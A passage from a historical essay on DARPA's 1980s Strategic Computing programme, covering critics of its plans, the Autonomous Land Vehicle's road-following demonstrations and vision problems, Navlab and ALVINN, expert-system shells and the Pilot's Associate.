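Lederberg's task force called DARPA's choice of three driving applications "absolutely right" and proposed others, including logistics and the simulation of warfare. But it warned readers of the plan against several misconceptions. DARPA would produce demonstrations of technology, which the services would still have to turn into usable systems. Faster hardware would not be enough, because the techniques of machine intelligence were developing more slowly. Nobody knew exactly how to do the vision, speech understanding or interpretation of a battle that the applications required.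 The task force gave rough figures for the gap between the laboratory and the battlefield. The ratios in the last column have been added here.

| | Laboratory demonstration | Life-or-death use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the database | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Rules | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Response time | 1 day | 1 second | 86,400 |

The task force thought parallel machines might be 10,000 times faster than existing ones. That would cut the laboratory system's running time from a day to about nine seconds, but only if it still had 100 rules and a small database. Larger systems would also need people to write more rules. According to the Defense Science Board, expert systems had until recently cost about $1,000 per rule. At that price, the 6,500 rules for the vehicle's navigation and the 20,000 for battle management would cost $26.5 million, more than half of DARPA's budget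 for all military applications in the first three years. Better tools could lower that figure, but it could rise if rules interact, because each new rule then needs checking against the others.

Two members went further in letters to Lederberg. Robert Everett ran MITRE, a non-profit company that designed defence systems, and had helped build SAGE, the computerised air-defence network of the 1950s. He supported research on expert systems and expected autonomous machines to become important eventually. But he was "unconvinced" that a thousand times more computing power would help much yet, because the military did not understand its own problems well enough. SAGE had tracked aircraft, guided interceptors and served about 60 operators at each centre with fewer than 100,000 instructions a second. Everett would trust a designer with a bigger computer if the current system did a useful job but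 could not follow enough aircraft, but he lost confidence in one who said that no useful job was possible on existing machines.

He also thought DARPA was automating the wrong people. The armed forces had large numbers of staff who collected reports and passed on orders. Replacing them would require a less intelligent machine and remove more people from danger than the battle management system, which would try to improve on an admiral's judgement. Everett made a similar point about the vehicle. The Army was finding it hard to reduce a tank's crew from four to three, and he asked how anyone could build a tank that needed no crew if nobody could build a successful one for two.

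Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, had managed development of IBM's System/360 software and written *The Mythical Man-Month*, a well-known book on why large software projects run late. He agreed with Everett and was blunter. He wrote that after a year of visits the task force had found "only two, or perhaps three" expert systems in operational use, whereas anyone relying on the plan would think the field much further along. He believed AI research had already paid for itself through by-products such as time-sharing and networks, but that twenty years of work on AI itself had produced little. He worried most that DARPA would draw the best young scientists into problems they could not yet solve.

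Brooks liked the programme's use of applications to direct research. He thought the Pilot's Associate was a sound idea if DARPA put a modest version into real aircraft early and improved it from pilots' experience. But he could see no credible path to the land vehicle, because computer vision was so far from what it needed. He also found it inconceivable that battle management technology would be ready on schedule for "any sane person" to use a battle plan written by a machine. In a separate appendix, he recommended more effort on powerful microcomputers, which the commercial market was already improving.

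The task force partly answered Everett and Brooks by pointing out that computers able to reply in seconds would give people a reason to improve the techniques and collect the knowledge, even if neither was ready. That supports building the machines, but it does not show that a vehicle could do reconnaissance by 1992. Most of the disagreement within the group was about timing, as Lederberg acknowledged, and hardly anyone disputed the importance of the research. Everett and Brooks could do little to change the schedule by then, since their letters appeared at the back of a report on a programme already in its second year.

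### Automated decisions and missile defence

The public opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). People worried about computers and nuclear war had started it in October 1981 as an electronic discussion group at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, where Conway then worked. Severo Ornstein, who had helped to build the ARPANET, and two other members, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published a critique in the February 1985 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, and Computers and People (1985) reprinted the critique.

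The critics objected to the reasoning behind the applications, not to the technology base or to military research as such. DARPA's planners had written that battles were becoming too fast for people to manage without computers and too unpredictable for existing computers, and had concluded that the military needed more intelligent ones. The critics replied that there might be no reliable way to make decisions under those conditions, "with computers or with humans". In that case, a better machine would only encourage commanders to rely on it.

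The critics took their evidence from the American missile-warning system, which regularly gave false alarms. The causes had included a moonrise, a flock of geese, a faulty chip that put random numbers into a message about incoming missiles, and a training tape that an operator loaded on the wrong drive. Each time, people realised something was wrong in time to stop the response. The critics argued that an expert system could not do this, because common sense depends on a huge stock of experience and nobody knows beforehand which part of it will matter. Someone giving a friend directions, for example, does not list every fallen tree and flat tire that might get in the way.

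Cooper replied in the magazine's March issue, and the argument continued there until August. The Defense Science Board's answer to the complaint that large programs were unmanageable was to propose expert systems that would translate finished code back into a readable specification, so that people could audit it. This would help catch mistakes in turning a specification into code, but it would not have helped much with the geese failure, which came from an event the designers had not anticipated.

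CPSR also suspected that Strategic Computing was a front for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the shield against Soviet missiles that Reagan had announced in March 1983 and the press called "Star Wars". Cooper had named both programmes, as Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* recounts, and some of the missile-defence research had started at DARPA. The planners had used missile defence as their extreme example of people having to rely almost completely on automated systems.

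Cooper made the suspicion worse at a Senate hearing on SDI on 25 April 1984. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked whether a president would have time to approve an attack on Soviet missiles just after launch. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that when Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, Cooper interrupted: "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." According to the official record, Biden answered that he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you". Ornstein, Smith and Suchman took Cooper's remark as evidence that he thought computers could correct human judgement. It may just have been a bad answer from an irritated witness. Cooper privately opposed SDI, did not expect its technologies to work in his lifetime, and said later that he had moved as many of them as he could out of DARPA to get rid of them.

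Critics had little reason to suspect that SDI was hiding spending in Strategic Computing, a programme of $95 million a year. SDI had its own office and about $2 billion, $1.6 billion of it from existing missile-defence research. The two programmes were technically connected, however. In 1988 Chris Hables Gray, whom Gizmodo quotes, argued that the software to run a missile shield would need the advances that Strategic Computing was supposed to deliver. The Defense Science Board also listed missile defence among the uses of the new machines. The critics' phrase "killer robots" had some basis too. The first vehicle was only a scout, but the planners had invited readers to imagine driverless vehicles on "reconnaissance and attack missions".

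Others disliked what the programme was doing to research. Jacky, in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, recalls that a generous sponsor of general-purpose computing had become "militant and politicized". In 1984 Newman complained that Cooper was telling Congress he wanted computers designed specifically for military uses, although DARPA's defenders had always said its research was as useful to industry as to the Pentagon. The forum's moderator replied that earlier work on image understanding had also had military targets and had still benefited industry. He thought the only change was that the military had become bolder in describing its own importance. These objections did little harm in Washington, and Conway believed that CPSR's opposition had made the programme more credible in the Pentagon.

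*Strategic Computing at DARPA* (Stefik, 1985) assessed the programme more favourably in July 1985, in the same magazine that had published the CPSR critique. Its summary on the ACM's website describes the programme as ambitious and "basically sound", with problems of definition and perhaps too much scheduling. Those faults were fairly serious because the parts of the plan depended on one another.

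### Promises and requirements

Sociologists have since studied how promises like DARPA's affect the technology they describe. Harro van Lente set out the basic mechanism in his thesis *Promising Technology* (1993). When someone claims that a technology could do a certain thing and others find the claim credible enough to act on, it gets onto agendas and attracts money and staff. The people who took the money then have to show progress, so they turn the promise into requirements, with specifications and deadlines. Sponsors who doubt the promise may still pay because they fear that a rival will fulfil it first. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Mads Borup and colleagues, 2006) reviews this research and treats expectations as one of the forces that shape a technology, whether or not they prove accurate.

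Fear of a rival fits this case well, since Battista wanted to spend more before he had been given a detailed promise. There is also early evidence that promises were becoming requirements. Lederberg's task force described the three applications as problems "against which to measure" the technology, although DARPA had reserved the right to change them. In July 1984 Cooper dropped "Initiative" from the programme's name because he wanted to run it as routine business, and because the word in a budget document prompted Congress to ask for new results.

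Borup and colleagues also discuss Donald MacKenzie's study of missile guidance. He found that the people who make a technology know its weaknesses and are fairly uncertain about it. Outsiders who oppose it are also fairly uncertain. The most confident people are those in between, who are committed to the technology but don't build it. Congress and CPSR roughly match this pattern. Feigenbaum doesn't, because he built expert systems and was among the most confident people in the debate.

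Roland and Shiman explain the sale with another concept, interpretive flexibility, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used in 1984 to describe how different groups can see the same object as different things. Their best-known example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, which athletic young men saw as a test of nerve and many others saw as dangerous. They call it "closure" when the groups settle on one version and the other meanings disappear. Different groups likewise saw Strategic Computing as an answer to Japan, a source of weapons or a way to pay for laboratories. Congress settled whether to fund it, but the groups went on disagreeing about what it was for. In 1985 David Mizell told a conference that it was "already a success" because "we've got the money".

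The idea explains how such different people could support one plan, as happens in nearly every large public programme. It is more useful here for working out which promises could become requirements. Nobody could easily hold DARPA to "machine intelligence" because the term could mean almost anything. It would be easier to judge whether DARPA had reached a vocabulary of 10,000 words by 1992, and easier still to judge whether a vehicle had driven a set distance in front of an audience.

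## The driverless vehicle and its public demonstrations, 1984–1989

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the easiest part of Strategic Computing for outsiders to judge, because it had to drive a set course in front of visitors. Clinton Kelly, who managed it at DARPA, issued news releases and invited reporters to watch. He was an engineer with a long interest in robots and had once paid for one that did backflips. He wanted the vehicle to walk on legs until colleagues persuaded him that wheels would be much less trouble.

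### A schedule ahead of the research

Kelly shared Cooper's view that a demanding application would pull research forward, and he deliberately set hard milestones for the vehicle. He and Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. Kelly thought the answers far too conservative and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly still found too easy and the researchers too hard. Ohlander considered the vehicle a much bigger stretch than the other applications.

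The contracts then came in the wrong order. In August 1984 Martin Marietta won $10.6 million over 42 months to build the vehicle near Denver, with an option for $6 million more. Its engineers were supposed to fit the vehicle with vision software from a dozen research groups funded by a different DARPA office. That office chose most of the groups that August, but the paperwork was slow. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Rochester received their contracts in January 1985, MIT received its contract in August 1985, and three groups added later signed in 1986.

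DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one on the original schedule, perhaps to have the vehicle running in time for Congress's budget hearings. For the May run, Martin Marietta bought most of the vehicle's parts off the shelf and used a road-finding method from the University of Maryland, which was already developing a vision system. Because of the added demonstration, the vehicle first drove in public three months before MIT joined the research.

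### How the vehicle followed a road

The vehicle was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, about the size of a small delivery truck, with a diesel engine, three racks of computers and an air conditioner. It turned like a tank, by slowing or reversing the wheels on one side. The Martin Marietta engineers Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*, describe how it drove:

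1. A colour video camera took a picture, and an image processor stored it as separate red, green and blue images.
2. The vision program combined the three images to make the pavement stand out, blurred the result to hide the texture of the surface, and labelled each point as road or not road.
3. It traced the edges of the road and calculated where they lay on the ground. A single picture contains no depth, so the program had to assume something about the ground's shape. It treated the first 15–20 feet as flat. Beyond that it assumed that the two edges were parallel, and used the point where they seemed to meet to estimate the slope.
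4. It produced a "scene model", a list of points along the centre of the road. Each point had a confidence score, which was lower if the calculated width of the road was too narrow.
5. A second program compared these points with the previous path, threw out doubtful scene models and drew a smooth curve through the points that remained.
6. A third program checked the vehicle's position against that curve 25 times a second, using gyroscopes and wheel counters, and adjusted the steering.

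The engineers planned for a new scene model every 2.4 seconds, so the vehicle was always driving on an old picture. The further it went on one path, the further it could drift from the centre of the road. Lowrie and colleagues estimated the sideways error in metres after $D$ metres as

$$E = 0.3 + 0.02D$$

They wanted to stay within half a metre of the centre, which made the longest usable path 10 metres. If the computer took $T$ seconds to process a picture, the vehicle would still be using the resulting path up to $2T$ seconds after the camera had taken it, because the computer needed another $T$ seconds for the next picture. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, the vehicle therefore had to satisfy

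$$2Tv \leq 10$$

At 5 km/h this allowed 3.6 seconds per picture, so 2.4 seconds was comfortable. At 10 km/h it allowed 1.8 seconds. Two Army engineers, Leighty and Lane (1985), report in *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* that the vehicle needed 1.75 seconds per picture when it reached that speed, which left almost no margin. The 60 km/h in DARPA's original plan would have allowed 0.3 seconds, even on a road as simple as this one.

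### From one kilometre of road to open country

The May 1985 course was a kilometre of paved road with gentle curves, and the target speed was 5 km/h. DARPA allowed the vehicle to drive without visual guidance for up to 25% of the distance. The engineers had surveyed the centre of the road to within 15 cm, so the vehicle could follow a stored map when the camera program could not find the road's edges.

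The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, 870 of those metres (86%) under visual control. It comfortably met the vision requirement, but its average speed of 3.5 km/h missed the target. The vision program produced 238 scene models, or one every 4.5 seconds. If each model took that long to process, the formula above gives a top speed of about 4 km/h, which may explain why the vehicle was slow. The software overrode the vision program 18 times, mostly for less than a metre. If the vehicle drove blind only during those overrides, a few long ones must account for most of the 146 metres driven without visual control.

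Leighty and Lane gave the target speed of 5 km/h as the speed of the run, rather than the speed achieved. DARPA announced that the vehicle had driven 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle. According to *Historical Perspective*, the National Academies' history of robot vehicles, a Stanford cart in the late 1970s had needed about ten minutes to travel each metre. DARPA's claim was therefore reasonable for machines that had to interpret a scene. But in 1971 an earlier Stanford cart had followed a painted white line at a slow walking pace, although only for about 15 metres.

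The demonstrations became harder every few months. In the table, "1985 target" means an objective that Martin Marietta published for that year, which sometimes differed from what DARPA asked for on the day of a demonstration.

| Date | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km at 5 km/h, over 75% under visual control | 1,016 m at 3.5 km/h, 86% under visual control |
| November 1985 | Up to 10 km/h, a sharp curve, a stop at a T-junction, then turn round and drive back, with no blind driving | Passed, but often behaved erratically |
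| June 1986 | 1985 target: up to 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles on the road | 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h, including a near-hairpin bend |
| October 1986 (technical review) | Avoid obstacles | Steered round obstacles, and reached 20 km/h on a clear stretch |
| August 1987 (experiments) | 1985 target: 10 km across country at 5 km/h on a route it planned itself | Drove across country on its own route, at 3.5–5 km/h in these and later trials |
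| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h, average 10 km/h, avoid obstacles on the road | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h, steered round plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h |

The vehicle passed nearly every test but was falling behind schedule. Martin Marietta had listed obstacle avoidance at 20 km/h for 1986 and cross-country driving for 1987. In October 1986 the vehicle avoided obstacles and reached 20 km/h, but separately. The formal demonstration in November 1987 again tested obstacle avoidance on a road. The vehicle did drive cross-country that year, but in experiments by a team from Hughes, the aerospace company developing its route planning.

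The distances were never entirely clear either. Lowrie and colleagues gave 20 km for 1986, while Leighty and Lane gave 5 km, even though Leighty worked for the Army laboratory that administered the contract. The 4.5 km drive in June 1986 covered almost all of the shorter distance but less than a quarter of the longer one.

The Hughes experiments were probably the most impressive result. *Autonomous cross-country navigation with the ALV* (Daily, Harris and colleagues, 1988) describes them as the first in which a robotic vehicle crossed open country using a map and its own sensors. The vehicle drove round gullies, bushes and rocks, including obstacles not on its map. Hughes had connected the route planner closely to the sensors, so the vehicle could react to an obstacle without waiting for a full new plan. The trials continued for about a year, and the vehicle completed roughly 75% of its runs.

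But the sensors could reliably detect only obstacles at least two or three feet high, and according to the National Academies, the team chose routes that had no smaller ones. The 75% success rate therefore applies to terrain that suited the equipment, and a scout on a battlefield would not have been able to choose its terrain that way.

### Why each program suited only some roads

Vision was much harder than Kelly or Martin Marietta had expected. The same software might find the road one day and lose it the next. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987), by another group of the company's engineers, explains why.

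Pavement at the Denver site was slightly blue and the dirt beside it was reddish. The program subtracted the blue image from the red one, halved the result and treated low values as road. It set the threshold by sampling places where it predicted there would be pavement. The invented numbers below show how this worked and how a shadow could make it fail.

| Surface | Red | Green | Blue | (Red − blue) ÷ 2 | Blue ÷ total |
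|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement in sun | 120 | 125 | 130 | −5 | 0.35 |
| Dirt in sun | 150 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Dirt in shadow | 40 | 32 | 24 | 8 | 0.25 |

With the dividing line at 10, the program separates sunlit pavement from sunlit dirt. The shaded dirt has the same colour as the sunlit dirt, but all its values are smaller, so the difference between red and blue shrinks to 8 and the program labels it as road. The program could therefore label a shaded ditch as road.

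Dividing blue by the total brightness, as in the last column, removes this error if shade dims every colour equally. Real shade does not, because much of its light comes from the blue sky. Turk and colleagues found that a version of this method did well in bright sun with strong shadows, but that the simple subtraction was more dependable overall. They also tried treating sunlit and shaded road as two separate colours, but had not yet used that method to drive the vehicle.

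Other faults came from the road. Heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the pavement, where it either looked like the shoulder or spoiled the colour samples. In autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the surface. Repair crews left patches of new tarmac in a different colour. The engineers fixed some problems one at a time. For example, they had first sampled the same 125 points in every picture, but on a curve some of those points fell on dirt or grass. They wrote a routine to predict where the road would be and sample there.

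Finding the road in the picture was only half the job, because the program still had to turn it into a shape on the ground. Martin Marietta and Maryland went through four ways of doing this, each of which suited different ground:

- The "vanishing point" method of May 1985 relied on the two edges appearing to meet in the distance. A pothole at the side of the road could make them appear to spread apart, and the program then calculated that the road folded back over the vehicle.
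- The "flat earth" method assumed that the whole visible road lay on the plane under the wheels. It was fast and reasonably good on level ground, but it went wrong on hills and whenever the body of the vehicle rocked.
- The "hill and dale" method assumed that the road had a constant width, and raised or lowered its estimate of the ground to fit. It coped with hills but not with curves or junctions. If the colour program made the road slightly too wide, this method turned the error into an uphill slope.
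- The "zero bank" method could handle hills and curves together but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

Faster computers would have helped with the last of these, as DARPA's planners had hoped. Leighty and Lane also report that at 10 km/h the image processor was already too busy to analyse data from the camera and the laser scanner at the same time. But extra speed would not have enabled the program to distinguish between a shadow, a repair and a hole when it detected a dark patch.

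The laser scanner, which Martin Marietta added for the second demonstration, measured distance directly and so avoided the problems of colour and shadow. On a road, the software could assume where the ground was and treat anything that stuck up from it as an obstacle, but this assumption often failed in open country. The scanner also registered a dense bush as a solid object, although the vehicle could have pushed through it. Ditches were a serious problem because they drop below the ground instead of sticking up from it.

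### What the demonstrations displaced

DARPA had intended the vehicle to be a shared test bed as well as a showpiece. Lowrie and colleagues expected outside researchers to start using it in early 1986. They also warned that unless the work stayed focused on general, long-range problems, the programme would become "shortsighted" and not produce the technology for the later demonstrations.

Preparations for the June 1986 demonstration began in December 1985. In the last two months the team ran more than 400 tests, including 60 runs of the full course, and the vehicle's engine wore out before the end of the year. This work left the team little time to install a university's experimental program, which might fail and probably would not help with the next demonstration. DARPA had added to the pressure in December 1985 by requiring an annual technical review.

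The deadlines also affected which methods the engineers chose. They used the flat-earth method partly because it was fast and good enough for the test road. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a car park. Some problems, such as the best way to divide a picture into regions, are easier to study at low speed, but the milestones required increasingly high speeds. Charles Thorpe, who led the road-following work at Carnegie Mellon, feared that the programme's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

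Researchers would have had trouble using the vehicle even without the demonstrations. Denver was a long way from most of the universities. Martin Marietta's computers did not run Unix, the operating system that academics used, and had no ARPANET connection until at least late 1987.

Kelly's approach can also be defended. Visible progress gave Congress and the armed services a reason to stay interested, and a laboratory program that sorted pixels would have been much harder to show them. It is unclear how much this helped. DARPA still had a severe budget crisis in 1986, and the Army, the intended customer, never took much interest. One officer complained that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. The Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle at the time, so even a perfect run might not have persuaded it.

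There is better evidence for Kelly's other achievement, getting a defence company and university researchers to work together. They met at workshops lasting up to five days. Martin Marietta was standoffish at first but became keen on help once its engineers found out how hard vision was. It enrolled an employee in Thorpe's group, and a Carnegie Mellon researcher spent time in Denver. In 1986 the university supplied a path planner and an obstacle-detection routine. The following summer the vehicle received Warp, a parallel computer that Carnegie Mellon had developed with money from Strategic Computing. *Obstacle avoidance perception processing for the autonomous land vehicle* (Dunlay, 1988) describes how Martin Marietta used Warp to combine laser and camera data and locate obstacles. This was the kind of transfer from research to application that the 1983 plan had promised.

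The driverless vehicle project depended heavily on Carnegie Mellon. DARPA had asked the university to combine the other groups' vision programs into a single system that everyone could use. Carnegie Mellon eventually decided to write the software it needed itself, because other laboratories' programs were hard to connect and often failed outdoors.

The vehicle had another use. Good Science Project quotes Richard Van Atta, who wrote technical histories of DARPA, as calling it one of the first real tests of image-understanding techniques in practice. Researchers learned about glittering pebbles and tracked dirt because a company had to drive on the same road month after month. But they could have learned the same things from a slower vehicle with no audience, probably for less money.

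On 6 November 1987, the day after the last formal demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited Denver to decide what should come next. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said Martin Marietta spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a show, when it should have been integrating new ones from the research groups. Kanade's university ran a competing vehicle, so he had an interest in the outcome, but the company's choices described above support his criticism.

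DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and turned the vehicle into a full-time test bed. Few researchers came, and many of those who did only wanted to record sensor data to take home. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed would cost another $3–4 million a year. DARPA cancelled the test bed in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency. Work stopped that winter, which is presumably why the National Academies date the end to 1989.

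The vehicle therefore never attempted the harder objectives that Leighty and Lane had listed for 1988 to 1990. The last was to cross 20 km of wooded country and drive 50 km on paved and unpaved roads at up to 50 km/h. Martin Marietta's successor, Lockheed Martin, later held a 25th-anniversary reunion, which Kelly attended. FlightGlobal credited the project with helping to prepare the way for modern ground robots.

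### Navlab and ALVINN

Ohlander had expected the demonstrations to crowd out research, and he wanted to see what a university could do "with a lot less money". In May 1985 Carnegie Mellon proposed to convert ordinary Chevrolet vans into robot vehicles. The first two would together cost less than $1.2 million, and each additional van $265,000. Kelly resisted at first because the vans might take money and attention from his own vehicle. DARPA eventually paid for one, called Navlab, and dropped the others in the 1986 budget crisis.

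These figures, which make Navlab look at least ten times cheaper, are not quite comparable. The $13 million for the first phase in Denver paid for years of engineering and demonstrations, while the price of the vans left out most of the research that went into them. Navlab's main advantage was probably that researchers could ride inside with the computers and someone could drive it to a new site before handing over control, which made it easy to test on different roads. It moved at only 10 centimetres a second in its first tests, and the project did not have to make its failures public.

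Carnegie Mellon's robot before Navlab used black-and-white cameras. It had trouble finding the edges of grey asphalt in a park and sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, so the researchers marked the road with masking tape. Navlab had a colour camera and a laser scanner like the Denver vehicle's, and in November 1986 it followed a road through the same park for DARPA officials. In 1991, however, the university's researchers still believed that no single vision program could handle every kind of road.

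By then Dean Pomerleau, a researcher there, had found a way around part of the problem. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988), short for "Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network", describes a neural network that learned to steer. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by adjustable connections. ALVINN had three layers of units. The first received images from the camera and the laser scanner, the second combined these signals, and the third gave a steering direction.

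The network learned to steer from pictures of roads, without a programmed definition of a road edge. For each of many pictures, a training program compared the network's steering with the correct direction and slightly changed each connection to reduce the error. Pomerleau trained the first version on simulated roads, and in tests on Navlab the network could follow real roads "under certain field conditions".

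Pomerleau argued that earlier systems struggled partly because they processed every scene the same way, regardless of driving conditions. When he trained the network under different conditions, it learned to rely on very different features. Martin Marietta's engineers had to diagnose each new difficulty and write code for it, while ALVINN needed only new examples. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes later work in which ALVINN trained by watching a human driver steer instead of using simulated roads, and could take over in less than five minutes. It learned to drive on paved and unpaved single-lane roads and on wider roads with or without painted lines. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* adds courses with obstacles, both on and off the road.

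The National Academies credit ALVINN with raising speeds on roads from 20 km/h in 1988 to more than 80 km/h in 1991. By 1987, a vehicle built by a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had already reached 100 km/h on a motorway using simple road-edge detectors, even though it could not detect obstacles and could be confused by shadows or puddles. The variety of roads ALVINN could handle is therefore better evidence of progress than its speed, but the Denver milestones had given little weight to variety.

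ALVINN appeared too late for the Autonomous Land Vehicle and owed little to the 1983 plan, which had relied on stored knowledge and explicit rules for vision. But Strategic Computing had paid for the van on which Pomerleau tested it. Programs still had to be adapted to their surroundings, though ALVINN made this much quicker. In a later military programme, a network trained on a road between banks of tall grass ran into trouble after the grass was cut and turned brown.

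## Expert systems for pilots and commanders, 1984–1991

The programme's other two applications, the Pilot's Associate and the naval battle management system, depended much less on computer vision. They were mainly collections of expert systems, whose rules took a long time to write. Roland and Shiman report that MYCIN, Stanford's program for blood infections, took 20 person-years to reach 475 rules. At that rate, the 20,000 rules that DARPA wanted for battle management would have taken about 840 person-years.

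DARPA hoped to shorten the work by paying for a general-purpose "shell", an expert system with the knowledge left out. A shell contains a program that applies rules, a way to store them, and tools for entering and checking them. Each team would add only the rules for its own subject.

### The search for a general-purpose shell

A precedent for this was EMYCIN, a shell made by removing the medical rules from MYCIN, which accepted rules on other subjects. Expert systems were also starting to make money. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure its computers for customers, and by the mid-1980s estimated that XCON saved it $40 million a year. But XCON did a single job, while the 1983 plan called for software "substantially independent of particular applications". Saul Amarel, who took over IPTO in 1985, considered "generic expert system" a contradiction in terms.

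Ronald Ohlander, DARPA's AI manager, advertised for proposals in February 1984 and received fifty. He chose five groups to work on separate features and a Californian company, Teknowledge, to build the shell. Lynn Conway insisted that a second company also attempt the shell, so he added nearby IntelliCorp. Edward Feigenbaum had helped to found both companies, and neither had built anything on this scale. Teknowledge mostly did consulting. IntelliCorp had started in 1980 by selling biologists access to a gene-cloning program, and it released its first shell, KEE, in late 1983, when it was nearly out of money. The first contracts were worth $1.8 million to Teknowledge and $1.3 million to IntelliCorp.

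The shells had to combine most of what AI laboratories had learned about reasoning programs:

- Chaining in both directions. A program that chains forward starts from the facts, such as dim headlights, and applies rules until it reaches a conclusion. One that chains backward starts from a possible conclusion, such as a loose drive belt, and looks for facts to support it.
- A blackboard, which is a shared store where separate programs post partial results for one another. Hearsay-II, the Carnegie Mellon speech system, had introduced it.
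- Reasoning under uncertainty, for cases where the facts or the rules are incomplete.
- Truth maintenance, a record of which conclusions rest on which assumptions, so that the program can withdraw a conclusion when an assumption turns out to be false.
- Hypothetical situations, so that the program can compare several plans before choosing one.
- Enough speed to be useful in a cockpit or a command centre.

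Researchers had worked on all of these features before, but no one had put them into one product. One difficulty is that combining them multiplies the work the program has to do. If a program has ten doubtful reports, each of which may be true or false, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible combinations. A program that explores them all has to keep a separate set of conclusions for each combination, record what each conclusion rests on, and still answer in time. A programmer who knows the subject can discard most of the combinations, but the designer of a shell has a harder job because which ones are safe to ignore depends on the subject.

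Teknowledge's shell, ABE, was late and lacked much of what the company had promised. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work, concluded that, at least in the near term, joining such different components would still require "intelligence on the part of developers". IntelliCorp added several of the features to KEE, including hypothetical situations and explanations of results. But after Richard Fikes, its research leader, left in October 1987, each researcher concentrated on one part of the larger system and nobody made the parts work together.

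Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in the autumn of 1987, believed that expert systems owed their success to clever specialised programming rather than any general principle. He told both companies to expect nothing after their current contracts. General Motors, an investor in Teknowledge, wanted its expert systems in the programming language C, but DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend money on converting ABE from LISP. These problems made a usable product less likely, although Roland and Shiman think a true general-purpose tool was too ambitious anyway.

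Hayes-Roth reported that developers used ABE to model the Pilot's Associate and to prototype one of the Navy's systems. But Teknowledge never produced a version of ABE that could run the finished applications, so their developers had to rely largely on custom software. In a 1987 article, Hayes-Roth gave the programme's goal as 10,000 rules or more, a third of the figure in the 1983 plan. When he revised the article for 1992, he left out any forecast of speed.

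### The Pilot's Associate

The Air Force was much keener on the Pilot's Associate than the Army was on the land vehicle. DARPA left most of the planning to Air Force engineers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Early studies divided the work among five expert systems, which would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess the situation outside, suggest tactics and manage communication with the pilot. Boeing built prototypes of four systems along similar lines. *Pilot's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) describes running them alone and with a flight simulator.

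The main programme began in February 1986 with two teams. Lockheed received $13.2 million for an air-to-air combat version, and McDonnell Aircraft received $8.8 million for one that would help pilots attack ground targets. According to Good Science Project, both companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next Air Force fighter. Putting the parts together was a worry from the start. In *I was awestruck by Lockheed's talent and vision*, David S. (2013) recalls a planning meeting where each group of specialists explained its contribution. When somebody asked who would integrate the contributions, nobody answered until he suggested Lockheed.

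The table shows the main demonstrations, all of them in simulators.

| Date | Team | What the system did | Running time compared with flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1988 | Lockheed | Dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission, advised on evasion and released flares | 6 times as long |
| June 1988 | McDonnell | Completed one of six planned mission segments with all its software connected | About 120 times as long |
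| February 1989 | McDonnell | Completed three segments with simplified software | Real time (the target was 10 times as long) |
| November 1989 | Lockheed | Reasoned from less perfect sensor data, with some programs rewritten in faster languages | – |
| October 1990 | McDonnell | Planned and replanned the attack phase of two kinds of mission | Real time not required |

How fast a system must be depends on its user. Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the record of a 1990 workshop held by the American, British and German air forces, distinguishes avionics, which may need 30 updates a second, from a human pilot, who can wait a second or two. At the speed McDonnell had reached in June 1988, advice that should have taken two seconds would have taken four minutes. An aircraft at 450 knots would have flown 30 nautical miles in that time. At Lockheed's speed, the advice would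 have taken 12 seconds, during which the aircraft would have flown 1.5 nautical miles.

McDonnell's software ran so slowly because it was designed for a computer that did not exist. Three Air Force officers on the project, Carl Lizza, Sheila Banks and Michael Whelan, explain the problem in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a NATO symposium. Studies had found that 70–90% of the work in a rule-based program was matching rules against facts. The engineers therefore split the knowledge into very small rules, which a massively parallel machine with one shared memory could match simultaneously. But they had only six LISP machines and a small conventional computer. To imitate the shared memory, the machines had to copy every change to one another and stay synchronized.

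The team had also used a commercial shell, ART, and some of its general features took up a lot of computing time and memory. One of these let ART keep several hypothetical situations open at once, which helped with planning. DARPA was paying Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to combine this kind of feature with others.

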